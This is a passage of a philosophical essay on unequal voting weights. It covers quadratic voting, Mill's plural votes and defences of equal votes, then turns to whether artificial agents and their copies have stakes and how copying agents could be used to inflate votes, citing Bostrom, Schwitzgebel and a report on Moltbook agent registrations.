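Angell and Huseby's most serious objection is that people who disagree about justice should settle the disagreement together by voting, and weights based on one theory of justice take that decision away from them. A utilitarian who drops the priority for the worse off still faces this problem, because she too has to choose a measure of welfare. The group cannot solve this by voting on the measure, since it would first have to decide how much each vote on that question should weigh.

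### Buying votes at a quadratic price

Quadratic voting needs no official to assess anyone's stakes. Voters buy votes for or against a proposal, and the side with more votes wins. A voter who buys v votes pays v² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) defends a version in which the group then divides the money equally among all voters.

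A flat price per vote would not work. Suppose votes cost $1 each and every vote raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point. Someone who would gain $1,000 from a project expects $10 from each vote and keeps buying. Someone who would lose $50 expects 50 cents from each vote and buys none. The lone supporter would win even against a hundred such opponents, who would lose $5,000 between them.

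Under the quadratic price, each further vote costs more than the last. A voter with stake u, for whom a vote changes the outcome with probability q, expects to gain qu from one more vote. The cost of the next small fraction of a vote rises at the rate 2v. She stops buying when the two are equal:

2v = qu, so v = qu/2.

If q is the same for everyone, each person buys votes in proportion to her stake, and the side with the larger total stake wins. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, point out that only a quadratic cost has this property. With a cost of v³, for instance, votes would grow with the square root of the stake, so someone with four times the stake would buy only twice as many votes.

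Posner and Weyl illustrate quadratic voting, in which the price of a voter's votes in dollars is the square of their number, with thirty voters in three groups of ten. Each member of Anne's group gains $1,600 from a project, each member of Bruce's loses $800 and each member of Carla's loses $400. Under majority rule the project fails by twenty votes to ten, although it would leave the thirty voters $4,000 better off in total. Under quadratic voting, if voters expect an extra vote to have a one in a hundred chance of changing the outcome, each member of Anne's group buys eight votes, each member of Bruce's buys four and each member of Carla's buys two, so the project passes by 80 votes to 60.

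The assumption that q is the same for everyone is false, as Lalley and Weyl themselves show. They model voters whose values come independently from one known distribution. If that distribution leans towards the project, a single voter near the opposite extreme may buy enough votes to overturn the result. But as the group grows, the chance that it contains such a voter shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to its size, and the expected loss of welfare approaches zero. Posner and Weyl, who founded a company to sell quadratic voting, add that in simulations a few dozen voters were almost always enough.

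A harder problem is that these stakes are measured in money. Suppose a town has five poorer residents for every rich one. Each of the five would pay $100 for a playground, and the rich one would pay $1,000 to prevent it. If $1,000 matters as much to her as $100 does to each of them, all six have the same amount of welfare at stake. The playground wins under majority rule. With q at one in a hundred, the rich resident buys five votes and the others buy half a vote each, so the playground loses by 5 to 2.5. The poorer residents each get back about $4 for a loss they value at $100.

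Posner and Weyl have a good answer when a proposal only moves money. Imagine a law that takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives $50 to everyone in the richest 1%. Under quadratic voting, each winner would pay at most $49, which buys seven votes. The fifty losers for each winner could defeat the law by each spending 25 cents on half a vote. For parks and other public goods, Posner and Weyl concede that the rich would have more influence than under simple majority voting. They reply that rich people often disagree with one another, that their payments go back to everyone, and that they already buy influence through lobbying and campaign spending. These replies may make quadratic voting look better than current politics, but they don't show that willingness to pay measures welfare.

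One remedy is to give every voter the same number of tokens to spend instead of money, so that the rich have no advantage. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes such a version, though it warns that voters who collude can avoid the rising number of tokens required for each extra vote. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) studies fixed budgets that voters spread over several issues. But a token spent on one issue can't be spent on another, so a voter's spending shows only how much she cares about an issue compared with her other concerns. Someone with a great deal at stake in everything gets no more influence than someone with a little at stake in everything. Equal budgets therefore work best when voters' total stakes are about equal, which is the original premise of equal stakes applied to the whole agenda instead of a single issue.

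### Mill's extra votes for the educated

Mill wanted everyone to have a voice, but he also wanted to weight votes by knowledge, so that educated people would have several. He thought it a personal injustice to deny someone a say in matters where they have the same interest as others, but he wanted each opinion "counted at its worth, though not more than its worth" (quoted in Bengtson and Nielsen 2025, *Having enough of a say*).

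According to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, Mill believed that educated people understood the issues better and could judge them more impartially. His proposal to give them extra votes depends on both claims. Suppose 40 of 100 voters are graduates with two votes each, and a subsidy would give every graduate 1 unit of welfare and take 1 unit from everyone else. If people vote for their own interests, the subsidy passes by 80 votes to 60 and lowers total welfare by 20 units, even if the graduates understand its effects perfectly well.

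Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that expertise does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests, or an inclination to advance them. This seems to be the strongest objection to Mill. Experts can still persuade others in debate, where the people who will live with the result can judge the advice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do accept extra votes for the better informed where all voters have the same interests and differ only in what they know.

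They also warn that an official finding of low moral competence would hurt the people who received it. They accept a minimum standard such as a voting age, which carries little stigma because most children mature at similar ages, but they would treat everyone above that standard alike. A utilitarian can count this hurt against Mill's scheme, but she cannot rule the scheme out on principle, because whether it raises welfare depends on how often votes are about facts and how often they are about conflicting interests.

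### Utilitarian reasons to keep equal votes

The possible gain in welfare does not by itself justify unequal weights, because the calculation assumes that someone already knows the stakes and will use them honestly. In the group with stakes of 3, 1 and 1, the right weights raise expected welfare from 2.5, the result under equal weights, to 3. If the designer mistakes Omar for the person with the large stake and lets him decide, expected welfare falls to 1. She therefore has to pick the right person more than three times out of four to do better than equal weights, even if identifying that person takes no time or money.

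Weighting votes by stakes would be difficult in practice. Angell and Huseby concede that an official body might find the data very hard to gather, and that gathering them might invade people's privacy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme would need a separate weight for each voter on each pair of options, which means 45 weights per voter when there are ten options. Part of the difficulty is that officials cannot look inside human beings to see how much something matters to them. But any voter that wants to win, human or artificial, has an incentive to exaggerate its stakes.

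Unequal weights are also open to abuse. Whoever sets them can decide more outcomes than any single voter, and usually has a stake in those outcomes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention that older systems denied the vote to people without property, partly on the reasoning that politics concerned only taxpayers. An argument from proportional stakes was thus used to exclude people with a great deal to lose. Equal votes are easier to police, because anyone can check that each person cast one ballot, while checking that someone deserves a weight of 2.3 would mean repeating the whole assessment. Equal votes limit the opportunities for abuse without removing them, since officials can still tamper with the electoral roll or draw unfair districts. This reason for equal votes applies to human and artificial voters alike, wherever the person or body that sets the weights can gain from setting them badly.

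Voters also need protection against neglect. Azrieli's model takes the proposals as given, but politicians choose what to propose and have little reason to court people whose votes hardly count. Neglect can therefore give people with little voting weight the high stakes that would have justified more. Posner and Weyl admit that quadratic voting would have been useless against the racial segregation laws of the American South, because Black southerners could not vote at all. The risk of neglect is a strong argument for giving everyone a vote but a weaker one for equal votes, since a politician would still court people with four fifths of a vote each. Having a vote also does little to protect a minority that always loses. The argument from neglect assumes that voters have interests of their own that others easily overlook, which is true of people but might not be true of every possible voter.

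Finally, differences in stakes may even out over many decisions. A childless voter may later care about schools, and most people who live long enough come to care about pensions. Where stakes shift like this, nobody has a claim to a permanently larger vote. This argument depends heavily on how human interests change over a lifetime.

Taking turns at losing spreads the losses fairly but does not prevent them, so it supports equal votes over permanent weights but does not weaken the case for quadratic voting or for weights set decision by decision. Angell and Huseby describe three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who favors it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. If the large stake is 5 and the small ones are 1, equal votes reject all three proposals, although adopting them all would leave each person 3 units better off. Posner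 and Weyl describe the reverse case, in which each project brings two people a gain of 100 each and a third person a loss of 300. A majority approves every project, and if the three take turns bearing the loss, each is 100 worse off after three projects.

Abstention may recover some of the loss. As Brighouse and Fleurbaey note, a 40% minority with high stakes can win under equal votes if enough of the indifferent majority stays home, which in this case means more than a third of them.

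### Defences that do not rest on welfare

All of these reasons could fail if measurement became easy and the officials were honest. Some philosophers defend equal votes on grounds that would still hold. Niko Kolodny, as Bengtson and Nielsen describe his view, holds that democracy protects people from objectionably unequal relations with one another. Having less power than others over common decisions is part of what it means to be their inferior. The unequal power is itself wrong, even if nobody feels worse for it, so a larger sum of welfare would not remove the objection.

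Bengtson and Nielsen think that people are owed enough of a say, not necessarily an equal one. They still defend equal votes, because they argue that political influence is a positional good, meaning that its value to a person depends on how much others have. A person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, and nearly powerless if everyone else has two. When two people vote on how to divide a cake, the one with 49% of the voting power is as powerless as someone with 1%. Bengtson and Nielsen conclude that an unequal say leaves someone without enough, and they deny that extra well-being can make up for it. A utilitarian has to reject that last claim, because utilitarianism permits any loss of influence that produces a large enough gain in well-being.

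They prefer their view to Kolodny's kind of equality partly because a society where nobody has a vote is perfectly equal. It is still worse than one where everybody votes, because nobody in it has a sufficient say. They are more cautious about a democracy of five million in which one random person has a second vote. They argue only that if this tiny advantage makes the others unequal, it also leaves them without a sufficient say.

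The cake example proves less than Bengtson and Nielsen need. With three voters whose weights are 3, 2 and 2, any two form a majority, so all three have the same power despite their unequal weights. Bengtson and Nielsen could accept this, because they care more about influence than about ballots, but then their argument does not strictly require one vote each. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's challenge also remains. The usual argument from equal respect to equal power is made with roughly equal stakes in mind, and it is much weaker when one person's home is at risk and the others would only have to take a different route to work.

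These defences depend on facts about human beings to different degrees. Bengtson and Nielsen point out that people who have one vote while others have two may lose status and self-respect. That loss reflects human sensitivity to rank, and a utilitarian can count it. Kolodny's argument requires voters who can stand to one another as equals or inferiors, whether or not they mind being inferior. The arithmetic of positional goods holds for any voters, since one vote against a million is weak whoever casts it. But the claim that every voter is owed enough of a say presupposes that all voters have equal moral worth, which the arithmetic cannot establish.

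## Which artificial agents have a stake, and whether copying multiplies it

A *copy* is an agent that someone makes by duplicating another agent's program and current state. It may diverge from the original afterwards. The homeowners' association has spare electricity from its new solar panels. Ruth, Omar, Ines, Tom and Lena want to heat the pool with it (option A), while ten copies of one program vote to power a room full of computers (option B). With one ballot each, B wins by ten to five.

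The ballots do not show whether B also brings more welfare. The copies might be tools that vote as instructed, or they might have good and bad experiences of their own. Even if they have experiences, it is not obvious that ten copies in the same state have more at stake than one.

### Votes that follow principals

A program without welfare has no stake of its own, so its ballot represents a stake only if the program votes on behalf of someone who has one. Suppose all ten copies belong to Vera, another member of the association, who wants cheap computing for her business and casts no ballot herself. The ten ballots then represent only her stake of 1. The association could let her cast one vote, or give each of her programs a tenth of a vote, with the same result. If ten neighbours had each sent one of the programs, the ten ballots would represent ten stakes.

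In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes a political system that gives each citizen exactly one artificial delegate. She argues that direct democracy fails in large societies because nobody has time to read every bill. A delegate could read them all and vote according to its owner's political views and priorities. The owner would decide how much freedom to give it and could step in on particular questions. Since each citizen has one delegate, the number of votes would match the number of people with stakes, however many programs were running.

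The proposal works for a utilitarian only if each delegate's vote follows its owner's interest. Lavi worries that someone could manipulate the delegates through the digital media they get their information from. Even a small slant could change the result if it affected many delegates in the same way. Suppose 540 of 1,000 citizens prefer A, and a slant towards B makes one in ten of their delegates vote for B. A then gets 486 votes and loses. If one in ten of all the delegates had instead voted the wrong way at random, A would still have won with about 532 votes, because mistakes on the two sides mostly cancel.

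Lavi also concedes that digital voting puts the secrecy of the ballot at risk. She replies that armies and banks manage similar risks, and that people care less about political privacy than they once did. This reply seems too quick, because a boss or a vote buyer who could inspect a delegate's record could punish the owner, and the delegate's vote would then reflect the boss's interest. Her most pressing worry is that the leaders who would have to set up the system would lose power by doing so, and she offers no solution beyond hoping that someone tries.

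A principal can also be an organisation. But a company's stakes are those of its owners, workers and customers. If those people already vote, a separate vote for the company's agent counts their stakes twice.

### Agents that may have welfare of their own

Political theorists disagree about who is entitled to vote on a group's decisions. Under the all-affected principle, it is everyone whose interests those decisions affect, while under the all-subjected principle, it is everyone subject to the group's laws.

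Read literally, the all-affected principle gives almost anything a claim to vote. A program that pursues a goal has interests in the same minimal sense as a virus, since a decision can help or hinder it. The obvious way to exclude viruses is to count only the interests of beings that can have experiences. The all-subjected principle has different requirements. A voter must be a legal person, a status that a legislature can grant to a river. Stricter versions also require a voter to be able to follow the law and judge whether its authority is legitimate.

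For a utilitarian who identifies welfare with good and bad experiences, an agent has a stake if it can have such experiences. Whether it can express that stake by voting depends on its capacity for judgement. An artificial agent might have only one of these capacities. A program that could suffer but could not understand a policy would have a stake and would need someone to vote on its behalf. If a program reasoned well about law but felt nothing, it could fill in a ballot, but its vote would represent no welfare.

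Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe an agent with both capacities. A company builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. By the time she is released, she has the mental abilities of an ordinary adult, but she cannot vote, own property or freely sign a contract. The company also stops her from developing political opinions, in case they annoy customers. Bradley and Saad argue that these restrictions wrong her, because a rational agent like Emma has a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect her. They add that a welfare officer inside the company would not be enough, because the company does not control the laws and institutions everywhere that copies of Emma will work.

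A utilitarian can agree that Emma has a stake and still doubt that her vote would reflect it. During training, the company deletes beliefs it dislikes and adjusts her values until she sincerely holds the ones it wants. She might then vote for whatever suits the company, against her own welfare, which would be worse than having no vote. The same is true of people raised to vote against their interests, but parents can't reset a child's beliefs and try again.

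In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) deny that experience is what matters. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's definition of a person as anyone with both a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. They think no current system has both capacities, but they argue that a system without any experiences could, and by Rawls's criterion it would then be a full and equal member of society. They reject a test of sentience partly because it would require machines to prove their sentience, which humans can't do to a determined sceptic either.

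Such a person would have no stake if welfare consists only of good and bad experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would count that against utilitarianism, since they object to any political system that inspects its citizens' inner lives to decide what it owes them. More evidence about machines would not end this dispute, because the two sides could agree on every fact about how a machine works and what, if anything, it feels, and still disagree about whether it should vote.

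Utilitarians who identify welfare with satisfied preferences have a middle position. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that one can attribute preferences to a machine without assuming that it is conscious. For example, a designer could give it a preference that someone press a certain red button at least once. It is hard to say how strong such a preference is. Karni and Weymark's scale gives every individual a range of exactly 1 between the worst outcome and the best. Shulman and Bostrom object that methods of this kind might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind, which, applied to voting, would entitle the thermostat to a vote.

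The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, opposes legal personality for all artefacts. She claims that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer. If true, this would settle much of the question, but the post is a short letter that leaves the argument to her longer papers. She also warns that anything people can manufacture and quickly replicate would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". This warning matters even if artefacts have welfare, because copies with real feelings might still vote as their owner trained them to. That is a reason to distrust their votes, but they could still have a stake in the outcome.

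### A vote worth 15%

There may be no way to tell whether a given system has experiences. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a system called Billy that has a 15% chance of deserving the full moral rights of a person. One response is to give Billy 15% of whatever a person would get, wherever it can be given in degrees. A rescue worker would then save seven Billies before one human being, but one human being before six Billies. Billy would also get 15% of a vote.

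The utilitarian formula for voting weights gives the same number, an expected stake of 0.15, if Billy's stake is 1 when he is a person and 0 when he is not. But the formula does not support a flat rate of 15% for every decision. Suppose the association is voting on whether to switch Billy off, and he would have ten times as much to lose as any human member if he is a person. His expected stake would be 1.5, so he should have more weight than Ruth.

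Schwitzgebel sees several problems with credence-weighted rights. A society that gives Billy 15% of a vote and 15% of the usual legal protection is oppressing him if he is a person. If he is not, large numbers of Billies could still swing elections against people who do have something to lose. The 15% figure would also be hard to justify precisely or agree on. And some rights can't be scaled down neatly. If the penalty for cheating someone is normally six times the amount taken, a person who cheated Billy would pay only 0.9 times that amount and still make a profit.

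The charge of oppression does not refute the utilitarian case, since a calculation of expected welfare already includes the harm to Billy if he is a person. It does draw attention to a risk that the expected total doesn't show. Suppose 100 Billies vote for B and ten humans vote for A, all with stakes of 1. The expected stakes are 15 and 10, so B should win. But the Billies all have the same design, so either all of them are persons or none is. Choosing B therefore has an 85% chance of making ten people worse off for nobody's benefit, and a 15% chance of a net gain of 90. If the 100 voters were instead unrelated systems, each with an independent 15% chance of being a person, it would be about 90% likely that more than ten of them were persons. A strict utilitarian treats the two cases alike because the expected total is the same, but anyone who objects to sacrificing people's interests for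 what are probably ordinary machines will see a difference.

Schwitzgebel thinks "patchy" rights would be more workable, with full rights in some areas of life and none in others. He finds it easier to defend withholding the vote and the right to reproduce than withholding free speech or protection from assault, because easy reproduction combined with full voting rights could have huge and unpredictable political effects. A utilitarian might accept this if the other rights protected most of what Billy had at stake, though Billy would still depend on the goodwill of politicians who didn't need his support. Schwitzgebel would prefer that people not create such doubtful cases unless it is truly necessary.

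Even a very small chance that an agent has a stake can matter. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to give Emma less than a 1% chance of having interests comparable to a human's. At 1%, a thousand copies of Emma would have the same expected stake as ten people, if a thousand copies have a thousand times the stake of one.

### One experience or ten

Bostrom asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. *Duplication* is the thesis that there are two, which feel the same but are distinct. *Unification* is the thesis that there is only one, with both brains underlying it. He leaves aside whether there are one or two persons, since one person might have two experiences at once, or two persons might share one.

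Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is ethical. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no objection to it on grounds of suffering. Torturing someone would also be less bad if a brain in exactly the resulting state already existed elsewhere. He finds this far-fetched. He adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case random processes somewhere produce every possible state of a human brain. If Unification is also true, every possible pain already exists, and nothing anyone does can cause or prevent one.

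His second argument is about evidence. In an infinite universe, some astronomers correctly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin, and a few with faulty instruments read 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because correct readings are far more common than faulty ones. But if exact repetitions of an experience merge into one, each possible experience occurs only once, so the experience of reading 2.7 is no more common than that of reading 3.1, and measurements are much weaker evidence about the world.

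The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification with a thought experiment. Two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive the same inputs while a surgeon swaps them piece by piece. You don't cross the table at any point in the process, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where a person is, and that it gives no reason to deny that each end of the table has a stream of experience throughout.

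An infinite universe causes more trouble for utilitarians than Bostrom's argument suggests. If the universe already contains infinite pain, another painful experience leaves the total infinite even if Duplication is true. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan discuss a similar problem about bringing a cake to infinitely many people whose total well-being is already infinite. They observe that a weaker principle gives the right answer, namely that we should bring the cake if it makes everyone better off. By a principle of this kind, an extra pain can count as bad if Duplication is true, but if Unification is true there is no extra pain. So Bostrom's argument still works, but it needs something other than a simple sum.

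Intuitions about pleasure are less favourable to Duplication. Suppose ten computers run the same happy mind in perfect step and an operator switches off nine of them. Duplication implies that nine tenths of the happiness is gone. Yet little may seem to have happened, because the remaining computer preserves every memory and plan. That reaction could be a judgement about survival, though, rather than the amount of happiness. If the ten minds were in agony, few people would call it pointless to switch off nine. For a utilitarian, then, Duplication seems better supported than Unification, but not by enough to rule Unification out.

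The number of copies of a mind can differ from the number of machines running it. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer lengthwise, so that every wire becomes two thinner wires. Drawing an imaginary line along a wire does not create a second copy, and neither does moving apart two halves that insulation already separates. He therefore concludes that the duplication happens when the insulation is added, because each half can then process different inputs independently. A computer that performs every elementary step twice, on paired components whose outputs rejoin at once, still runs only one mind.

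Unification also affects fewer votes than one might expect, because it applies only to experiences that are exactly alike. Copies that read different messages or talk to different people soon stop being in the same state. Even copies that are in the same state on election day may have separate stakes, because a stake depends on what would happen under each alternative. If option B lets the ten copies spend the winter doing ten different things, both theses count the ten different experiences that result. Unification reduces the ten stakes to one only if the copies would remain in the same state as each other all winter.

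### Persons who have not yet split

A principle of one vote per person requires counting persons, whereas utilitarians who add up experiences can leave that number open. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further, noting that an artificial person could split into any number of duplicates, merge them again, or go back to a saved version of itself. They doubt that there is any clear answer to how many persons such a system contains, and they ask how many votes it should have without settling on a number.

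Briggs and Nolan show that adding up welfare person by person can give strange results. They examine the philosopher David Lewis's theory of *fission*, where one person splits into two. Since each of the two later people has an equal claim to be the earlier one, Lewis held that two people existed all along and shared a single body until the split.

Suppose six people are dividing a pie. A first slice, one sixth of the pie, gives its eater 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before. Equal shares seem best. But suppose doctors will split one of the six into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's theory, a hundred people already share her body. If the other five give her their slices, they lose 160 units between them. Her enjoyment rises from 32 to 63, and this gain of 31, counted once for each of the hundred people, comes to 3,100. So a utilitarian who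 sums welfare over persons must give her the whole pie, even if she has digested and forgotten it before the operation.

Gradual change causes a similar problem. Lewis imagined a man who lives 969 years and whose memories and character change completely every 137 years. If a person cannot outlast such a change, every 137-year stretch of his life is a separate person. Briggs and Nolan note that, if time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many of these people would then attend his 300th birthday party. An artificial agent that ran for centuries and kept learning might be just as hard to count.

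A utilitarian can avoid these results by adding up experiences at each moment rather than persons. Before the operation there is one brain eating one slice, so by this count equal shares are best. A voter who expects to split into a hundred people has a claim to extra weight only in decisions whose consequences arrive after the split, because all hundred will then live with them. If the split is certain and everyone who will exist has the same stake, it would be reasonable to give her one vote on tonight's menu and a hundred on next year's pensions. In practice, the group would want some proof that she intends to split.

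### The claims of large numbers

If Duplication is true, there is no obvious limit to what a population of digital minds could have at stake. Shulman and Bostrom argue that software can reproduce as fast as people can supply computers for it, so a population could grow within a fraction of a human lifetime by as much as human populations grow over several centuries. Digital minds might also need less energy than humans. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If a month of life matters equally to the human and to each digital mind, that energy is worth 120 times as much to the digital minds.

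"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" uses the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, which Robert Nozick had earlier called a "utility monster". The least controversial argument that digital minds could have such strong claims to resources is based on their numbers, because it doesn't require any single digital mind to be happier or more important than a human being. The conclusion is also hard for non-utilitarians to avoid, since anyone who thinks the state should help those in need must account for a population whose needs could grow as quickly as the aid arrives.

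Digital minds may also have short lives, because an operator may delete one as soon as a better edition is available and immediately replace it with another adult mind. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if dying young is a great loss for a being that could have lived for a long time, these minds would have an especially strong claim to the resources that would keep them running. Each would have far more at stake in a vote on those resources than in a vote on the pool.

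Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. Giving each digital mind one vote looks like a clear example of the second mistake. Yet if the copies have ten thousand times as much at stake as the humans, a utilitarian cannot object just because their votes would decide the result. The objection must have other grounds, such as doubt about the copies' welfare, their owners' control over their ballots, or the possibility that someone made the copies in order to win.

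### Voting in blocks

So far each copy has cast its own ballot, but one delegate could vote for all of them, as a country's representative votes for its population in an international council. The delegate's ballot shows which alternative most of the copies prefer, but not how large the majority is. The right weight for this ballot depends on how the copies' interests are related.

The weight should match the block's expected total gain when its delegate wins. If every member has a stake of 1, that gain is the expected margin, meaning the number of members who gain minus the number who lose. In a block of 100 members who are each equally likely to prefer either alternative, independently of the others, the expected margin is only about 8, because the members will usually divide almost evenly. If their interests always coincide, it is 100.

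| Members in the block | Expected margin with independent interests | Expected margin with identical interests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 100 |
| 400 | 16 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 10,000 |

When the members of a block have independent interests, the expected margin for n members is approximately √(2n/π), so a block four times as large has only twice the expected margin. The best weights are therefore proportional to the square root of the block's size. When the members have identical interests, the best weights are proportional to the block's size. Both results assume that the interests of different blocks are independent of each other.

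Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018) recount in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* that Lionel Penrose first proposed the square-root rule in 1946, during discussions about the design of the United Nations. Penrose was concerned with influence rather than welfare, and wanted citizens of large and small countries to have an equal chance of affecting the outcome. If a country's n voters decide independently, as if by tossing coins, each has a chance of about √(2/(πn)) of tipping the balance. That is about 8% for 100 voters and 4% for 400. Because quadrupling the number of voters only halves each one's chance, the larger country's delegate needs only twice the influence to compensate.

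The two arguments agree because a member adds to the expected margin only when her vote tips the balance, in which case the block always decides as she wants. Otherwise, the decision is as likely to go against her as in her favour. The expected margin is therefore the number of members multiplied by each one's chance of being decisive, and 100 × 8% is 8. Kurz and colleagues cite Barberà and Jackson (2006) among those who study the problem by the utilitarian standard.

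Real institutions have sometimes come close to the square-root rule. Before the European Union changed its rules, Germany had 16.3% of the population and about 8.4% of the votes in the EU Council, while Malta had 0.1% of the population and 0.8% of the votes. Kurz and colleagues find that voting weights across the member states rose roughly with the square root of population. They also extend the theory to decisions about amounts, such as the level of a subsidy. For these decisions, square-root weights still give citizens approximately equal influence if everyone's preferences are independent, but weights should be roughly proportional to population if differences between countries are much larger than differences within them.

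Even a little agreement within blocks moves the best weights much closer to being proportional to block size. Suppose all members of a block agree on one question in ten and divide at random on the other nine. The expected margin is then about 17 for a block of 100 and about 1,070 for a block of 10,000. The larger block should therefore have over 60 times the weight of the smaller one, whereas the square-root rule would give it only ten times the weight.

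If ten copies who always agree each have a separate stake, their agreement is a reason to give their delegate more weight, because nobody inside the block loses when it wins. Constant agreement is a good reason to discount the copies as sources of information, but not to count them as one when adding up welfare. The welfare of ten beings with the same wish is ten times the welfare of one, as long as Duplication is true or their experiences differ.

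### Five humans and ten copies

Each of the five humans has a stake of 1 in the solar panel decision. The right result depends on how much total stake the ten ballots for B represent.

| What the ten copies are | Their combined weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that act for Vera | 1 | A wins |
| Tools that act for ten different neighbours | 10 | B wins |
| Minds with separate experiences | 10 | B wins |
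| Minds in perfect step, if Unification is true | 1 | A wins |
| 15% likely to be minds, with separate experiences | 1.5 | A wins |
| 15% likely to be minds, in perfect step, if Unification is true | 0.15 | A wins |
| Minds with independent interests, who vote through one delegate | about 2.5 | A wins |
| Minds with identical interests and separate experiences, who vote through one delegate | 10 | B wins |

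The delegate for the ten copies with independent interests gets a low weight because it cannot report that they all happen to agree. If those copies voted separately, B would win ten to five.

The association may be unsure both about the copies' welfare and about how to count it. Let p be the probability that the copies have welfare, and d the probability that Duplication is true. If the copies are in perfect step, the first has an expected stake of p and each of the other nine adds p × d, so their combined weight should be

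p × (1 + 9d).

B should win if this weight is more than 5. If the copies certainly have welfare, that requires Duplication to be more than about 44% likely. If Duplication is certain, it requires the copies to be more than 50% likely to have welfare. If the copies are 90% likely to have welfare and Duplication is 50% likely, the weight is 4.95, so A should win narrowly.

At Schwitzgebel's 15%, ten copies cannot outweigh the five humans, even if Duplication is certain. That would take at least 34 copies, or at least 66 if Duplication is only 50% likely.

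## Copying as a way to gain votes

Someone who wants the association to choose option B and can copy a program for a few cents could make 34 or 66 copies in an afternoon. The formula for voting weights assumes a fixed list of voters, so it doesn't protect against a voter who can add others to the list.

Suppose 1,000 agents favour A and 900 favour B. Each gains 1 unit of welfare if their side wins and nothing if it loses. If B's supporters make 101 copies of themselves, B wins by 1,001 votes to 1,000.

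| | Total welfare if A wins | Total welfare if B wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 1,000 | 900 | A |
| After copying, if copies have no welfare | 1,000 | 900 | B |
| After copying, if each copy has a stake of 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 | B |

If the copies have no welfare, the group has lost 100 units. If each copy has a separate stake, the majority's choice is right for the voters who now exist. But A's supporters could have reversed the result by making two copies of their own, and that result would also have been right for the voters who then existed, so the decision depends on who copies fastest.

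### A contest that uses up the prize

Suppose each side has one rich backer who values victory at V, and the side whose backer pays for more copies wins. Neither backer gets a refund. Economists call this an all-pay auction.

If a backer always spent the same amount, her rival could spend slightly more and win, or spend nothing if the amount was close to V. So suppose she picks her spending at random, with every amount from 0 to V equally likely. If he spends x, he outspends her with probability x/V, so his expected prize is V × x/V = x, which is what he paid. His expected profit is therefore zero for every amount up to V, and he may as well choose at random in the same way. Each backer then spends V/2 on average, so together they spend an average of V on a prize that a coin toss could have given to one of them for free.

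Cheaper copying does not reduce the total the two backers spend. If V is $1,000 and a copy costs 10 cents, they make 10,000 copies between them on average, which costs $1,000. If a copy costs 1 cent, they make 100,000 and still spend $1,000.

The result is hardly better when one side has more at stake. Suppose the supporters of A and B each act as a single bidder, with stakes of 1,000 and 900, and copies take so few resources to make that A's original lead of 100 votes makes no difference. In the auction's equilibrium, the two sides together use an expected 855 units on copying, and B wins 45% of the time. The expected total benefit after subtracting those units is 100, compared with 1,000 if nobody could copy.

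Real contests might waste less, because each of B's 900 supporters would prefer that the others pay for the copies, and because some of the money would buy computers that remain useful after the vote. But a single owner with a large stake cannot leave the payment to others, and neither can an agent whose copies all share its aims.

### Births and duplicates

People can also add voters by having children, but they rarely do so to win elections. A child cannot vote for about 18 years, and by then the issue the parents cared about has long been settled. Children are also expensive and may disagree with their parents. If a child has a 75% chance of voting as the parents would like, the parents can expect a net gain of only half a vote (0.75 − 0.25). An exact copy of an adult agent could vote immediately, and its maker could be fairly sure how it would vote.

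In *Strange Intelligence*, a draft paper about AI persons whose lives differ radically from ours, Schwitzgebel (2026) calls agents that can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters". They threaten any system of individual rights, because such a system needs persons who stay separate long enough to be counted. In the excerpt he published as *New in Draft*, a wealthy "Robo-Elon" creates a million duplicates just in time to register for the November elections. Letting the duplicates vote would give him a million extra votes, but Schwitzgebel thinks that if they can't vote, they are not fully equal to the person they duplicate. An agent that could merge with its copies would need to keep them running only until the polls closed.

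Copying could also cause problems outside voting. Robo-Elon could make his duplicates the day before a census, or the duplicates could all apply for unemployment benefits.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run would override the values of existing electorates.

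### Accounts on Moltbook

Multiplying voters is already easy where each account can vote. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding an unprotected database which showed that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, or 88 per owner. The site did not limit how fast agents could be registered, so anyone could add millions with a simple loop. It also had no way to tell whether an agent was an AI or a person with a script.

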